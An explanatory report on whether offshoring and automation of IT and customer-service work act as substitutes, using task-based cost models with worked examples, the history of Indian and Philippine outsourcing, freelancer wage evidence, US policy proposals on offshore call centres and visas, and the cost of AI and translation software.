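# Offshoring and automation of IT and customer-service work: whether they are substitutes, and which jobs each can reach

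## What are offshoring and automation, and what would make them substitutes?

Offshoring means moving work to another country, usually one where pay is lower. Automation means using software or robots to do work that people would otherwise do. Firms in rich countries have used both to cut the cost of information technology (IT) and customer service. For example, a bank that wants cheaper telephone support can hire agents in Manila or install software to answer customers' calls. Because it can also do both, economists ask whether offshoring and automation are substitutes, which take each other's place, or complements, which grow together. The answer depends largely on how "substitutes" is defined.

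### Location and ownership

In 2004, the US Government Accountability Office reported in *Current Government Data Provide Limited Insight into Offshoring of Services* that offshoring had no commonly accepted definition. Much of the difficulty comes from confusing it with outsourcing, which means buying work from another firm, at home or abroad. In the OECD paper *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs*, Broecke (2024) defines offshoring by where a task is done, while outsourcing depends on who owns the unit that does it, so a firm can do either without the other.

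All four combinations existed in the early 2000s. The foreign examples below come from UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2004*, a United Nations survey, and the domestic ones from Dossani and Kenney's *Lift and Shift* (2003), a field study of back offices in India.

| | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Own office** | A US company's call centre in a small Midwestern town, where wages are lower than in big cities | British Telecom's call centres in India, which handle directory inquiries |
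| **Contractor** | A small US firm that types up doctors' dictated notes | Infosys, an Indian company that writes software for Bank of America |

The right-hand column shows offshoring and the bottom row shows outsourcing. The Midwestern call centre is neither, although firms went to such towns to cut costs, as they later did in India, and probably saved 20 to 30 per cent. A captive centre, or in India a global capability centre, is an office abroad that belongs to the firm it serves. The business process outsourcing (BPO) industry consists of contractors that run call centres, back offices and support desks for client firms. Firms do not always stay in one cell. In 2004 Bank of America, which had been buying software from Infosys, announced its own back office in Hyderabad with at least 1,000 staff. Reshoring means bringing production back to the home country.

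Offshoring does not have to involve lower pay. Infineon, a German chipmaker, moved its customer logistics from 19 European locations to centres in Dublin, Munich and Kista in Sweden, and UNCTAD counted the Dublin centre as offshoring. In 2004, most offshoring of services was still between developed countries.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Firms seldom move or automate a whole job at once, so economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask who or what will do each one. Dossani and Kenney, for example, break handling a complaint into understanding it, classifying it, deciding on a response, carrying out the response and checking that it worked. Any of these tasks could in principle go to someone else. In the simplest version of this approach, each task goes to the worker at home, worker abroad or machine that can do it at the lowest cost with acceptable quality.

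Some invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose a firm receives billing questions and disputes, and all three candidates handle both well enough.

| | Cost per hour | Billing questions per hour | Cost of each | Disputes per hour | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at home | $20 | 10 | $2.00 | 5 | $4.00 |
| Agent abroad | $6 | 8 | $0.75 | 4 | $1.50 |
| Software | $20 | 40 | $0.50 | 6 | $3.33 |

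The software is the fastest at both tasks, but it handles only the billing questions. The disputes go abroad because the software's small lead in speed on them does not make up for its higher price. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) states the general result that people can keep work even when AI is more productive at every task, because the allocation depends on the relative price of humans and machines. This result requires machine time to cost something. If the software cost $8 an hour to run, a dispute would cost $1.33 and the software would handle both tasks.

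The domestic agent keeps only the calls that neither offshoring nor automation can handle well enough, or that the firm cannot separate from the rest of the job. The second condition matters more than is clear from the table. Dossani and Kenney describe a process that is 70 per cent database research and 30 per cent conversation with clients, and the firm can move none of it offshore unless it can separate the two. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) draws on theory in which the trade-off between the gains from specialisation and the costs of coordination determines the boundaries of a job. On that view, AI can split jobs and regroup their tasks even where it fully automates none of those tasks.

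Researchers distinguish what is possible from what is profitable. A task is automatable if a machine can do it, whether or not the machine is cheaper. It is offshorable if someone abroad could do it with little loss of quality, whether or not it has moved. The looser term "teleworkable" covers work that a person can do away from the workplace, whether nearby or in another country. Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the field, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that the usual exposure measures capture feasibility but leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that determine whether firms adopt a technology.

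### Software and robots

Software automation replaces human work on information. It ranges from simple scripts to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Despite its name, "robotic process automation" is also software. For instance, it can copy figures from an e-mail into an accounting system by clicking through the same screens a clerk would. A physical robot, by contrast, senses and acts on objects in a particular place.

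Services that store, process and exchange information became tradable because information can be sent electronically. UNCTAD gives the haircut as an example of a service that cannot be delivered at a distance. Software also works on information, and IZA World of Labor's *Offshoring and the migration of jobs* traces the overlap between offshoring and automation to codification. Once a firm has written a routine task down as precise instructions, it can give them to a machine or to a worker abroad. Much software support in the early 2000s already followed scripted decision trees, which a newly trained agent in Bangalore could follow about as well as a program could.

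Robots mostly substitute for people in other kinds of work, such as cleaning an office, cooking a meal or laying a floor. A person has to be on site to do this work, so the alternative to a robot is a local worker. The main exception is factory work, because a firm can make goods abroad and ship them home. A smaller exception is remote operation, in which a person elsewhere controls or assists a robot.

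### Three meanings of "substitutes"

Two inputs are substitutes in the task sense if both can do the same task to an acceptable standard. An agent in Manila who resets passwords and a program that does the same are substitutes in this sense, whatever they cost and whether or not any firm uses them. Measures of offshorable and automatable work are relevant only to this sense.

In the price sense, two inputs are substitutes if a firm buys more of one when the price of the other rises, and complements if it buys less. If A is the hours of agents' work a firm buys and p is the price of software, the two inputs are substitutes when ∂A/∂p > 0 and complements when ∂A/∂p < 0. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give self-checkout machines and cashiers as an example of easy substitution, and pilots and autopilots as an example of complements.

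Two inputs that can do the same task may still be complements in the price sense, meaning that when one gets cheaper, a firm buys more of the other. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 support calls a week, and agents in Manila answer all of them at $1 a call. Software could answer half of the calls equally well, but it costs $1.20 a call, so the firm doesn't use it. Then the price of the software falls to 20 cents. The firm switches half of the calls to software, and the average cost of a call drops from $1.00 to $0.60. At that cost, the firm extends telephone support from its business customers to all its customers, and calls rise to 25,000 a week. Agents still answer half of them, which is now 12,500 calls, a quarter more than before the firm used software. The software and the agents are therefore complements here, even though both can answer the same calls.

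If calls had risen only to 15,000, the agents would have been left with 7,500, and the two inputs would have been substitutes. When software takes a share s of the calls, the agents' work grows only if total calls grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − s). Calls must more than double if software takes half of them, and rise more than tenfold if it takes nine tenths. This kind of complementarity is therefore harder to sustain as software takes over more of the work.

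Automation can also increase offshoring even if the number of calls doesn't grow. Software that drafts replies or translates may make agents abroad good enough to take calls that the firm used to keep at home. The firm then buys more software and more foreign labour, and the agents at home lose the work.

Evidence on whether the two are substitutes in the price sense is hard to get. In *Are Software Automation and Teleworkers Substitutes?* (2023), Baldwin and Okubo used repeated surveys of around 10,000 workers in Japan and found that investment in automation software and in remote-work software tended to go together. They read this as preliminary evidence that the two are complements, but call it far from definitive. They are right to be cautious, because a firm that likes digital tools may buy both kinds whatever they cost. A proper test would track how firms' use of one changes after the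 price of the other changes.

In the employment sense, calling offshoring and automation substitutes means that they move a country's total employment in opposite directions. They seem to do so in the Philippines, where a call centre that moves there from Ohio adds jobs and a program that answers its calls removes them. In the United States, both remove jobs, at least at first.

The later effect on total jobs is less clear. An IZA World of Labor article gives the example of a British bank that moves 500 back-office jobs to India. The loss of those jobs in Britain is the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the other direction, because the bank's costs fall, it may grow and hire in Britain, and its customers have money left over to spend elsewhere. The article cites an estimate for OECD countries that a 1 per cent rise in offshoring lowers employment in the same sector by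 0.15 per cent in manufacturing and 0.08 per cent in services. These figures leave out other sectors, where some of the gains and losses would fall. Automation also has both effects, and it can raise employment if lower prices lead people to buy a great deal more. Whether offshoring and automation are substitutes in the price sense therefore does not determine what happens to total employment. The firm with 25,000 calls gave its agents in Manila more work, but that does not show how many people answer telephones in the two countries together.

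### How the work first went abroad

India's software exports began with programmers sent to work for clients abroad. According to *Origins and Growth of the Software Industry in India* (Dossani, 2005), the computer maker Burroughs asked its Indian sales agent, Tata Consultancy Services, in 1974 to send programmers to install software for an American client. The work started to move to India in the mid-1980s, after the Unix operating system and the C language had become common standards and the Indian government had cut tariffs on imported computers. With those standards, programmers no longer needed the same make of computer as the client. Exports were still only $105 million in 1990, but they reached $5.3 billion in 2000 and $12.2 billion in 2004. The largest exporters were Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro.

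Cheaper telecommunications and the year-2000 problem both helped offshoring in the late 1990s. The internet brought down the cost of sending data, and from 1999 India opened its state telephone monopoly to private companies, so firms could maintain a client's software from the other side of the world. The year-2000 problem arose because many old programs stored the year as two digits and could not tell 2000 from 1900. Much of the repair meant searching the code for date fields and widening the year to four digits, which was dull, well specified and urgent. This work brought in $560 million in 1998–99, or 21.1 per cent of India's software exports, according to figures from Nasscom, the country's software trade association, reported by Tech Monitor.

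That is a large share for a single job, but almost four fifths of exports came from other work, and total exports roughly doubled over the next two years as the repairs ended. The repairs seem to have introduced Indian firms to foreign clients more than they sustained the industry. The firms gained experience with those clients and with complex systems, and several went on to manage clients' entire IT infrastructure, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

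Back offices and call centres followed a little later. In the 1980s airlines had flown paper ticket stubs to Ireland or India for processing, but once the records were digital they no longer had to be flown. American Express set up a back office in India in 1993, British Airways in 1996 and General Electric in 1998. All were captive centres, meaning that the companies owned them. Nasscom, a trade association, counted 171,500 people in India working on business processes for overseas customers by March 2003, up from 106,500 a year earlier. It put the direct cost of a billable hour at $5.20 in India and $27.80 in the United States. Nasscom had reason to overstate the savings, but Dossani and Kenney thought that their own interviews at 46 firms supported the scale of them. Simple work, such as making outgoing sales calls, could be transferred within a month, while a complex back office might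 take a year.

Voice calls then shifted towards the Philippines. Sykes, an American contractor, had opened the country's first multinational call centre in 1997, according to Inquirer Business' *Timeline* (2018). Deregulation cut the price of telecommunications there too, which mattered because labour and telecoms together made up about 90 per cent of a BPO firm's operating costs, according to Euromoney's *Philippines tries to match promises with delivery*. The Philippine central bank estimated in *Results of the 2010 Survey of Information Technology-Business Process Outsourcing (IT-BPO) Services* that contact-centre employment rose from 65,006 in 2004 to 329,597 in 2010, and revenue from $587 million to $5.26 billion. The country overtook India in call-centre jobs at about that time. Industry estimates for 2011 were about 400,000 agents in the Philippines and up to 350,000 in India.

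Bend Bulletin's *Philippines leading a call-center revolution* (2011) reports that Filipino agents started at about $300 a month, compared with $250 in India and about $20,000 a year for a beginner in the United States. Executives said they paid more for Filipino agents because American customers found them easier to understand than Indian agents. Companies such as Delta Air Lines said they had moved call centres back to the United States to appease customers who were still dissatisfied.

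## How does a wage gap move IT and call-centre work abroad?

In 2011 a beginner in an American call centre earned more than five times as much as one in the Philippines, yet American companies kept some calls at home and brought others back. Companies gain from moving a task abroad only if the wage savings exceed the extra cost of doing it from a distance. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg modelled this comparison in *Trading Tasks* (2006; final version 2008).

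### Which tasks move

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg number a firm's tasks from 0 to 1, starting with the easiest to offshore. Suppose task i takes one hour at home, at wage w, and βt(i) hours abroad, at a lower wage w*. The function t(i) measures how hard the task is to do from a distance, so it rises with i. The factor β is the same for every task and falls when, for example, international phone calls get cheaper. The extra hours represent all the costs of distance, including supervision and mistakes.

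The firm sends a task abroad if βt(i)w* is less than w. The last task to move, I, is the one for which the two costs are equal:

w = βt(I)w*

Because the tasks run from 0 to 1, I is also the share of tasks that the firm does abroad.

Suppose an hour of work costs $30 at home and $10 abroad, β is 1.2, and t(i) = 1 + 2i. The easiest task then costs $12 abroad and the hardest costs $36. The home and foreign costs are equal when 12(1 + 2I) = 30, which gives I = 0.75, so three quarters of the tasks move abroad. If the foreign wage rises to $15, the equation becomes 18(1 + 2I) = 30, and I falls to 0.33. More than half of the offshored work returns, even though the foreign wage is still half the home wage.

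The firm saves much less than the wage gap suggests. Doing all the tasks once costs $30 if everyone is at home and $23.25 if three quarters of the work is abroad, so a wage that is 67 per cent lower cuts the firm's costs by 22.5 per cent. The rest of the gap pays for the extra hours. At a foreign wage of $15, the saving is only 7 per cent.

The amount of work that moves when wages change depends on how steeply t(i) rises. If every task took exactly 2.4 hours abroad, each would cost $24 at a foreign wage of $10 and $36 at a wage of $15, so all of them would leave at the lower wage and return at the higher one. A call centre whose calls are nearly all alike is closer to this case than a software company whose work ranges from fixing small bugs to negotiating with clients.

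The model also treats each task as separable from the others. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg acknowledge that some tasks are worth more when people do them close together, such as those of a nurse and a surgeon in an operating theatre. The same problem arises when a back-office process mixes research with client conversations.

### When offshoring raises wages at home

Offshoring can raise the wages of the workers whose tasks move abroad. If better communications cut β from 1.2 to 1.1 in the example, the share of tasks done abroad rises from 75 to 86 per cent, and the cost of doing every task once falls by $1.45, to $21.80. About $1.31 of that saving comes from tasks that were already abroad and are now cheaper to do there. The other 14 cents comes from the tasks that have just moved.

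This is the productivity effect acting on wages. The firm's costs fall as they would if its workers at home had become more productive. Industries that use a lot of this labour gain the most, so they expand and compete for the workers who do the remaining tasks. In a small economy that makes two products with two kinds of labour and sells them at fixed world prices, this is the only effect, so wages must rise. With the numbers above, a 1 per cent fall in β would raise the home wage by about 2.1 per cent.

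Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg describe that economy as a teaching device. When communications improve everywhere, world prices change. A large country that offshores low-skilled tasks produces more of the goods that depend on them, so the prices of those goods fall, and wages for low-skilled work may fall too. The workers whose tasks have moved must also find other work, which can push wages down further.

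The gain is smallest when offshoring begins, because the firm has no work abroad on which to save. To see when it outweighs the competition from displaced workers, take a small country that makes a single product. Wages for low-skilled work then rise only if

σηγ > 1 − θ

Here θ is the share of low-skilled tasks in the firm's total costs, and γ is the share of spending on those tasks that already goes abroad. How steeply the cost of distance rises at the last task to move is measured by η, and σ measures how easily firms can use more low-skilled work in place of skilled work. In the example, γ is 0.68 and η is 0.2. If low-skilled tasks make up half of all costs, wages rise only if σ exceeds about 3.7, and they fall at σ = 1, a common textbook assumption.

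The same reasoning applies to programmers when skilled tasks become easier to offshore. It leaves out unemployment, because in the model everyone who loses a task finds another at the going wage. In practice, a laid-off call-centre agent in Ohio may spend months out of work even if wages eventually rise.

### Pay and the cost of a seat

The wage gap depends on the type of work. According to Nasscom, back-office work in India cost less than a fifth as much as in America in 2003, but the gap is narrower among freelancers who compete online. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021) found that Indians on a global job platform earned about a third as much as Americans. Its data run up to the start of the 2020s and cover web developers, designers and customer-service workers.

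The full cost of a call-centre "seat" includes the agent's pay (including for time spent training or waiting for calls), a desk, a computer, software licences, telephone lines and a share of a supervisor's salary. Some of these cost about as much in Manila as in Ohio, so the percentage gap in seat costs is usually smaller than the percentage gap in pay.

Suppose an agent earns $20 an hour at home and $4 abroad, and all other costs add $6 an hour in both places. Pay is five times as high at home, but the seat costs only 2.6 times as much, $26 against $10. With the same β and t(i) as before, a firm that compared only wages would send every task abroad, while one that compared the full cost of a seat would send 58 per cent of them. Overheads also reduce the effect of rising pay abroad. If the foreign agent's wage doubles to $8, the seat there costs only 40 per cent more.

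### What makes distance costly

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg leave open why some tasks are harder to offshore than others, a difference they represent as t(i), but they list possible reasons from earlier research: a task may be difficult to describe in rules, someone may have to deliver it in person, or its output may be hard to transmit. Written rules also make supervision easier, because a manager in another country can check whether a worker followed each step. Work that depends on unwritten knowledge needs more frequent contact and more trust.

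Some jobs that can be done from abroad take more skill than some that cannot. By 2006 newspapers were reporting that workers in India read X-rays, developed software and prepared tax forms for Americans. All three take more training than cleaning an office, which must be done on site.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and internet companies, criticises offshore call centres in *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), a proposal for new rules. It argues that agents abroad may miss idioms and tone even when their English is good, and may have different ideas of good service. It says they may also know little about the company they represent, read from a script, or lack the authority to fix a bill.

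Security adds to the cost of offshoring. In 2015 the FCC reached a settlement with AT&T after finding that call-centre staff in three foreign countries had looked up and sold customer information needed to unlock stolen phones. To prevent this, a company has to pay for monitoring, encryption and limits on what agents can see, and some of those limits slow the agents down.

The FCC was making a case for bringing calls home, and its evidence on quality is weak. It relies heavily on individual complaints and industry articles. The satisfaction surveys it cites rate companies' call centres as a whole, without separating foreign from domestic ones. Some of the problems also come from outsourcing, which can happen within the US. A contractor in Ohio that serves ten clients may know little about each of them and read from the same script.

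Customers' difficulty in understanding an agent can still matter more than the agent's pay. In 2011 starting pay was about a fifth higher for Filipino agents than for Indian agents. If pay were the only cost, the Filipino agent would cost less per call whenever the Indian agent took more than 20 per cent longer to settle the same calls.

Staff turnover affects t(i) only to the extent that it differs between countries. Suppose training takes two months. An agent abroad who leaves after a year gives the firm ten months of work for twelve months of pay, which raises the cost of each working month by 20 per cent. If agents at home stay for two years, the same training raises that cost by only 9 per cent. The difference in turnover therefore raises the cost of the foreign agent relative to the domestic one by 10 per cent.

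How much time zones matter depends on the task. Manila is 12 or 13 hours ahead of New York, so agents there have to work at night to answer Americans' daytime calls. An offshore programmer who fixes bugs while the client sleeps may return the work by morning, but one who needs frequent answers from the client may lose a day over each question.

### Why the gap survives online

Online job platforms remove many of these obstacles by letting employers compare freelancers from around the world on one website. If that were enough to equalise pay, wages for similar work should have converged on these platforms. Brinatti and colleagues tested this on one platform, using the public profiles of 100,023 workers in 183 countries and detailed job histories for about 30,000 of them. All wages on the platform are in dollars, and in 87 per cent of the jobs the employer and the worker were in different countries.

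The worker's country accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in hourly wages. All the other measured characteristics, including occupation, experience, test scores and customer ratings, together accounted for 24 per cent. The employer's country accounted for almost none.

Workers in richer countries earned more, but wages differed much less than national incomes did. On average, workers in a country with half the income per head of another earned about 14 per cent less. The link between national income and pay was weaker but remained among people working for the same employer. It also barely changed when Brinatti and colleagues allowed for time differences, distance and a shared language, so those factors do not seem to explain why pay differs.

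Two explanations remain for why workers in richer countries are paid more: they may be better at the job in ways that test scores and ratings miss, or they may demand more because they could earn more locally. Exchange rates help separate the two. When the rupee falls against the dollar, an Indian programmer's skill doesn't change, but a job in Bangalore pays less in dollars. If skill alone set the programmer's pay for online work, that pay should stay the same in dollars.

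Brinatti and colleagues studied 88,399 wage changes between jobs that began from 2012 to 2020. When a currency fell by 10 per cent against the dollar, the dollar wages of workers in that country fell by about 2 per cent, other things equal, so they earned about 8 per cent more in their own currency than they would have otherwise. This is good evidence that workers' local alternatives affect their online pay. Differences in skill could also contribute to the wage gap, because a response to exchange rates over months cannot fully explain a gap that has lasted for decades.

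American freelancers ask for more because of their local alternatives, but employers must also be willing to pay it. Brinatti and colleagues assume that workers in different countries are imperfect substitutes, so employers don't hire only the cheapest. But the workers still compete. When competitors' wages changed by 1 per cent because of inflation or exchange rates abroad, a worker's wage changed by about 0.74 per cent in the same direction. At that rate, if Indians did a fifth of the work in a field and their wages fell by 10 per cent, other workers' wages would fall by about 1.5 per cent. Foreign competition can therefore lower an American freelancer's pay even if the freelancer keeps the job.

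The same data show which jobs American employers on the platform actually gave to people abroad:

| Occupation on the platform | Share of US employers' jobs done abroad |
|---|---|
| Specialists in business-management software | 95% |
| Mobile app developers | 90% |
| Medical translators | 90% |
| Paralegals | 36% |
| Contract lawyers | 33% |
| Grant writers | 30% |

Everyone in the table works remotely, so working over the internet does not by itself make a job easy to offshore. Contract lawyers and grant writers probably stay closer to home because they need to know American law or institutions. The percentages probably overstate offshoring in the wider economy, because firms that want foreign freelancers have a reason to use such a platform. Wages differed less between countries in occupations that were offshored more often, but this relationship explained only 9 per cent of the variation.

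### US measures that would change the cost

Several American proposals would make it more expensive to serve customers from abroad. In March 2026 the FCC proposed rules for the call centres of the communications companies it regulates, including a limit on the share of customer-service calls they can send abroad. The law firm Cooley's summary, *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers* (2026), notes that the FCC gave 30 per cent as an example and asked whether to phase in the limit. The FCC also asked about requiring companies to tell callers where an agent is, to transfer them to an American agent on request, and to keep some calls involving sensitive information in the United States. It took comments until 22 June 2026 and does not appear to have adopted final rules since.

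Giving callers the right to be transferred to an agent in their own country would raise the cost of offshoring without forbidding it. Suppose a call costs $1 abroad and $4 at home, so a transferred call costs the company $5. If a fifth of callers ask for a transfer, the average call costs $1.80. Offshoring remains cheaper as long as fewer than three quarters of callers ask for one.

An earlier FCC proposal, from October 2025, would label calls from abroad as foreign on the recipient's phone. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, warned that almost nobody would then answer offshore debt collectors or sales agents. The industry has an interest in predicting the worst, but even a modest fall in answered calls would raise the cost of each successful call. The label would not affect support lines, where customers make the calls.

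Senators Gallego and Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 in July 2025 (GovInfo, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill would require employers to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad. The department would put them on a public list, and they would lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans (Senator Gallego's office, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section*, 2025). The rules would also apply to employers that contract out at least 30 per cent of their call volume overseas, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup (*Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*). The bill was still in committee in June 2026. It would most affect companies that depend on federal money, since others would risk only bad publicity.

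A tax would work more directly. In September 2025 Senator Bernie Moreno proposed a 25 per cent tax on payments that American companies make to foreigners for services used by American consumers. In the model, the tax would raise β by a quarter for the work it covers.

Restrictions on H-1B visas, which let firms bring skilled foreign workers to the United States, may push work abroad. The Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas, which comes to about $17 an hour over three years of full-time work. A federal court had struck down the fee by July 2026, but a Senate bill would write it into law, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bill Introduced In US Senate Seeks 3-Year Pause On H-1B Visas* (2026).

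A firm facing the H-1B fee could hire an American or have the worker do the job from India. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who opposes the fee, predicted that firms would move the work abroad in Prokerala's *H-1B fee may drive American jobs abroad* (2026): "You can either onshore the talent or offshore the work". His prediction is most plausible for programming that doesn't require regular meetings with the client. For that work, offshoring may be cheaper than hiring on a visa was before the fee, because the firm pays an Indian wage instead of an American one.

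Companies that rely heavily on H-1B workers must normally attest that they tried to hire Americans first, but they are exempt for a worker who earns at least $60,000 or has a master's degree. Prokerala's *House bill seeks $140,000 H-1B wage floor* (2026) reports that another pair of bills, introduced in September and October 2026, would raise the salary threshold for this exemption to nearly $140,000. That would make it more expensive for Indian IT firms to keep staff in the United States, and again they could respond by hiring Americans or by doing more of the work in India.

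The earlier example, with wages of $30 at home and $10 abroad, shows how differently these measures work. The last row represents visa restrictions as a 10 per cent rise in the cost of labour at home.

| | Share of tasks abroad | Cost of doing all tasks once |
|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 75% | $23.25 |
| 25 per cent tax on payments abroad | 50% | $26.25 |
| 30 per cent limit on work abroad | 30% | $25.68 |
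| Labour at home costs 10 per cent more | 87.5% | $23.81 |

The limit brings back more work than the tax but costs the firm less, because the firm pays no tax on what stays abroad. The firm also keeps the easiest tasks abroad, which save it the most money. These figures are based on the assumption that every task a firm brings back goes to a worker at home, but a firm that can no longer send a call to Manila may give it to software instead.

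## How does replacing a worker with a machine differ from hiring a cheaper one abroad?

Suppose a task costs a firm $30 with a worker at home, $14 with a worker abroad (including the extra cost of distance) and $20 with a machine. The firm sends the task abroad. If offshoring were impossible, it would buy the machine, so cheap foreign labour delays automation. If the machine instead cost $40 at first and got 10 per cent cheaper every year, it would undercut the worker at home after three years but the worker abroad only after ten.

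Once the machine costs only $12, the firm automates the task and the job abroad disappears. Employment at home doesn't change, because the job had already moved abroad. Offshoring saved the firm $16 each time it did the task, and automation saves only $2 more, so the firm has little reason to cut its prices and expand. The productivity effect therefore does little to make up for the lost job.

Suppose the machine still costs $20 and the government taxes offshoring at 50 per cent. The worker abroad now costs $21, so the firm buys the machine and no job returns. Before the machine existed, a tax of more than 114 per cent would have brought the job home. Once the machine is available, no tax on offshoring can do that by itself, because the machine costs less than the worker at home.

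The same tax does bring back tasks that machines do badly. If a task costs $26 abroad, $30 at home and $35 by machine, the tax raises the cost abroad to $39, and the worker at home gets the job.

Most firms have tasks of both kinds. In the earlier example, tasks are numbered from 0 to 1, wages are $30 at home and $10 abroad, and task i costs 12 + 24i dollars abroad. Suppose a machine can do task i for 4 + 48i dollars, so that the easiest task costs $4 and the hardest $52. The machine then does the easiest third of the tasks, workers abroad do the next 42 per cent and workers at home do the rest.

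| | Machine | Abroad | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Machine available | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Machine becomes 25 per cent cheaper | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Machine at its original cost, 25 per cent tax on payments abroad | 54% | 0% | 46% |

The cheaper machine replaces every worker abroad before it replaces any at home. The tax also ends offshoring, but only half of the work done abroad comes home. Both results depend on the assumption that the tasks easiest to offshore are also the easiest to automate. That is plausible for work that follows written rules, but a machine that was good at tasks that can't be offshored would replace workers at home first.

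On-site work cannot be done from abroad. If a robot cleans an office for $20 and a local cleaner costs $30, the robot replaces the cleaner regardless of wages in Manila or the tax on offshoring.

### Software that makes offshoring easier

Some software makes workers abroad more useful instead of replacing them. For example, when the worker and the customer speak different languages, machine translation lowers t(i), the extra time a task takes from a distance. If it cut the hours needed abroad by a twelfth for every task in the example, the share of tasks done abroad would rise from 42 to 59 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the increase would be tasks previously done by workers at home, and the rest would be tasks previously done by the machine.

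The best evidence that translation increases trade comes from eBay. In 2014 the company replaced Bing Translator with its own system for buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America, who search in Spanish for items that Americans list in English. The new system was only moderately better. Language experts accepted 91.4 per cent of its translations of common searches, compared with 84.4 per cent of Bing's. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared the change in American sellers' exports to these countries with the change in their exports to countries without the new system, and found that the system raised exports by 17.5 to 20.9 per cent, depending on the period.

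The published version of the study has a lower figure, 10.9 per cent, which is equivalent to making the world 26 per cent smaller for the goods in question, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. The effect was larger for items with long titles and for inexperienced buyers, which supports the explanation that better translation helped people understand what they were buying.

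The eBay translation study looked at sales of goods, and nobody's job moved. A customer with a billing dispute needs a conversation, not just a translated title. Brynjolfsson warned against generalising from the result, because eBay had to change little else to benefit. A company that wanted people in Manila to answer calls in German would still have to train and supervise them. But the software of 2014 was much worse than today's, so the study may understate what translation can now do for trade.

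Teleperformance, one of the largest call-centre companies, has introduced software from Sanas that softens Indian agents' accents during calls, and it plans to extend this to the Philippines, Latin America and Africa, according to Inquirer's *Teleperformance launches accent translation AI for Indian agents*. Twelve of the 20 largest customer-service contractors have partnered with Sanas, according to CX Today's *Teleperformance Uses AI to Neutralize Indian Call Center Agent Accents*. The claims that the software improves efficiency and customer satisfaction come from Sanas itself. If it works, it weakens one reason American companies paid more for Filipino agents than for Indian ones. It does not help an agent who misses an idiom or lacks the authority to fix a bill.

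Software that suggests replies may also favour offshoring, but only if it helps agents abroad more than agents at home. If both become 15 per cent faster, agents abroad remain cheaper by the same proportion. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, 2023) reported that an AI assistant raised the number of issues support agents resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. It also improved their English, particularly among agents outside the United States, which would reduce the disadvantage of using agents abroad.

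### Scale, errors and income

A firm can move simple calls abroad within a month, but it must then pay someone for every additional call. Software usually costs less to run but more to set up, because the firm has to connect it to customer records and test it. Suppose moving calls abroad costs $50,000 up front and $1.50 per call, while software costs $300,000 up front and 50 cents per call. The software becomes cheaper overall after 250,000 calls. A bank with five million calls a year reaches that number in less than three weeks, but a small firm with 20,000 calls a year needs more than 12 years. The small firm may still automate if a vendor spreads the set-up cost over many customers and charges by the minute.

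Software is also quicker to expand. A contractor that needs 500 more agents for Christmas has to recruit and train them, while a firm that uses software can rent more computing power. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, contrast software with physical robots, which manufacturers have to adapt to a particular place. A better AI model can run on all the available computers at once, but robots already in a factory keep their old abilities.

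The cost of mistakes can outweigh a lower price. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models the choice between a person and an AI system by adding the cost of risk to each. The risks include errors, absence and staff turnover for people, and unreliability, rule breaches and damage to the firm's reputation for AI. Suppose the software above makes a serious mistake in one call in 100 and the agent abroad in one in 200. The agent is then cheaper if a serious mistake costs more than $200.

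Software and human agents with the same average error rate can still pose different risks to a firm. An agent who misunderstands the refund policy gives wrong refunds only to the customers who reach that agent. Software that misapplies the policy may do so for every customer who asks, and the firm can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. But the firm can correct the software once, while it may have to retrain hundreds of agents.

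Wages abroad tend to rise as more firms hire there, while AI has been getting cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Measuring the AI economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. These figures imply that the price of a given amount of AI output fell by almost 90 per cent a year. The costs of a firm that automates its calls would fall by less, because it also pays for telephone lines, integration and support.

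The two choices also send the firm's money to different people. Much of what it pays for an agent in Manila becomes wages there, while what it pays for AI goes to software companies and data-centre owners, many of them in the United States. If a Philippine contractor rents American AI to answer calls, part of its export revenue goes to the United States. *AI as a Service* (2026), from AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, warns that relying on foreign AI could affect countries' external accounts and who benefits from higher productivity. The size of these effects depends on how well each country can use AI and on what it supplies to the AI industry.

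### What a minute of conversation costs

Good public data on these prices is scarce. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) lists the following prices for 2026, taken mostly from guides published by companies that sell voice AI or outsourcing. The figures in cents use the paper's exchange rate of 85 rupees to the dollar.

| | Rupees per minute | US cents per minute |
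|---|---|---|
| Human agent in India, all costs included | 8–20 | 9–24 |
| Human agent in India or the Philippines, converted from dollar prices | 8.5–23 | 10–27 |
| Voice AI managed by a vendor | 4–9 | 5–11 |
| Cheapest voice AI, without integration or support | 0.4–2 | 0.5–2 |

A human agent in India costs about twice as much per minute as managed voice AI, based on the midpoints of the ranges that Ravindran and colleagues give, though they write that the agent costs four to five times as much. The cheapest human agents cost less than the most expensive managed AI. Even the factor of two may be too high, since many of the companies behind these figures profit from automation.

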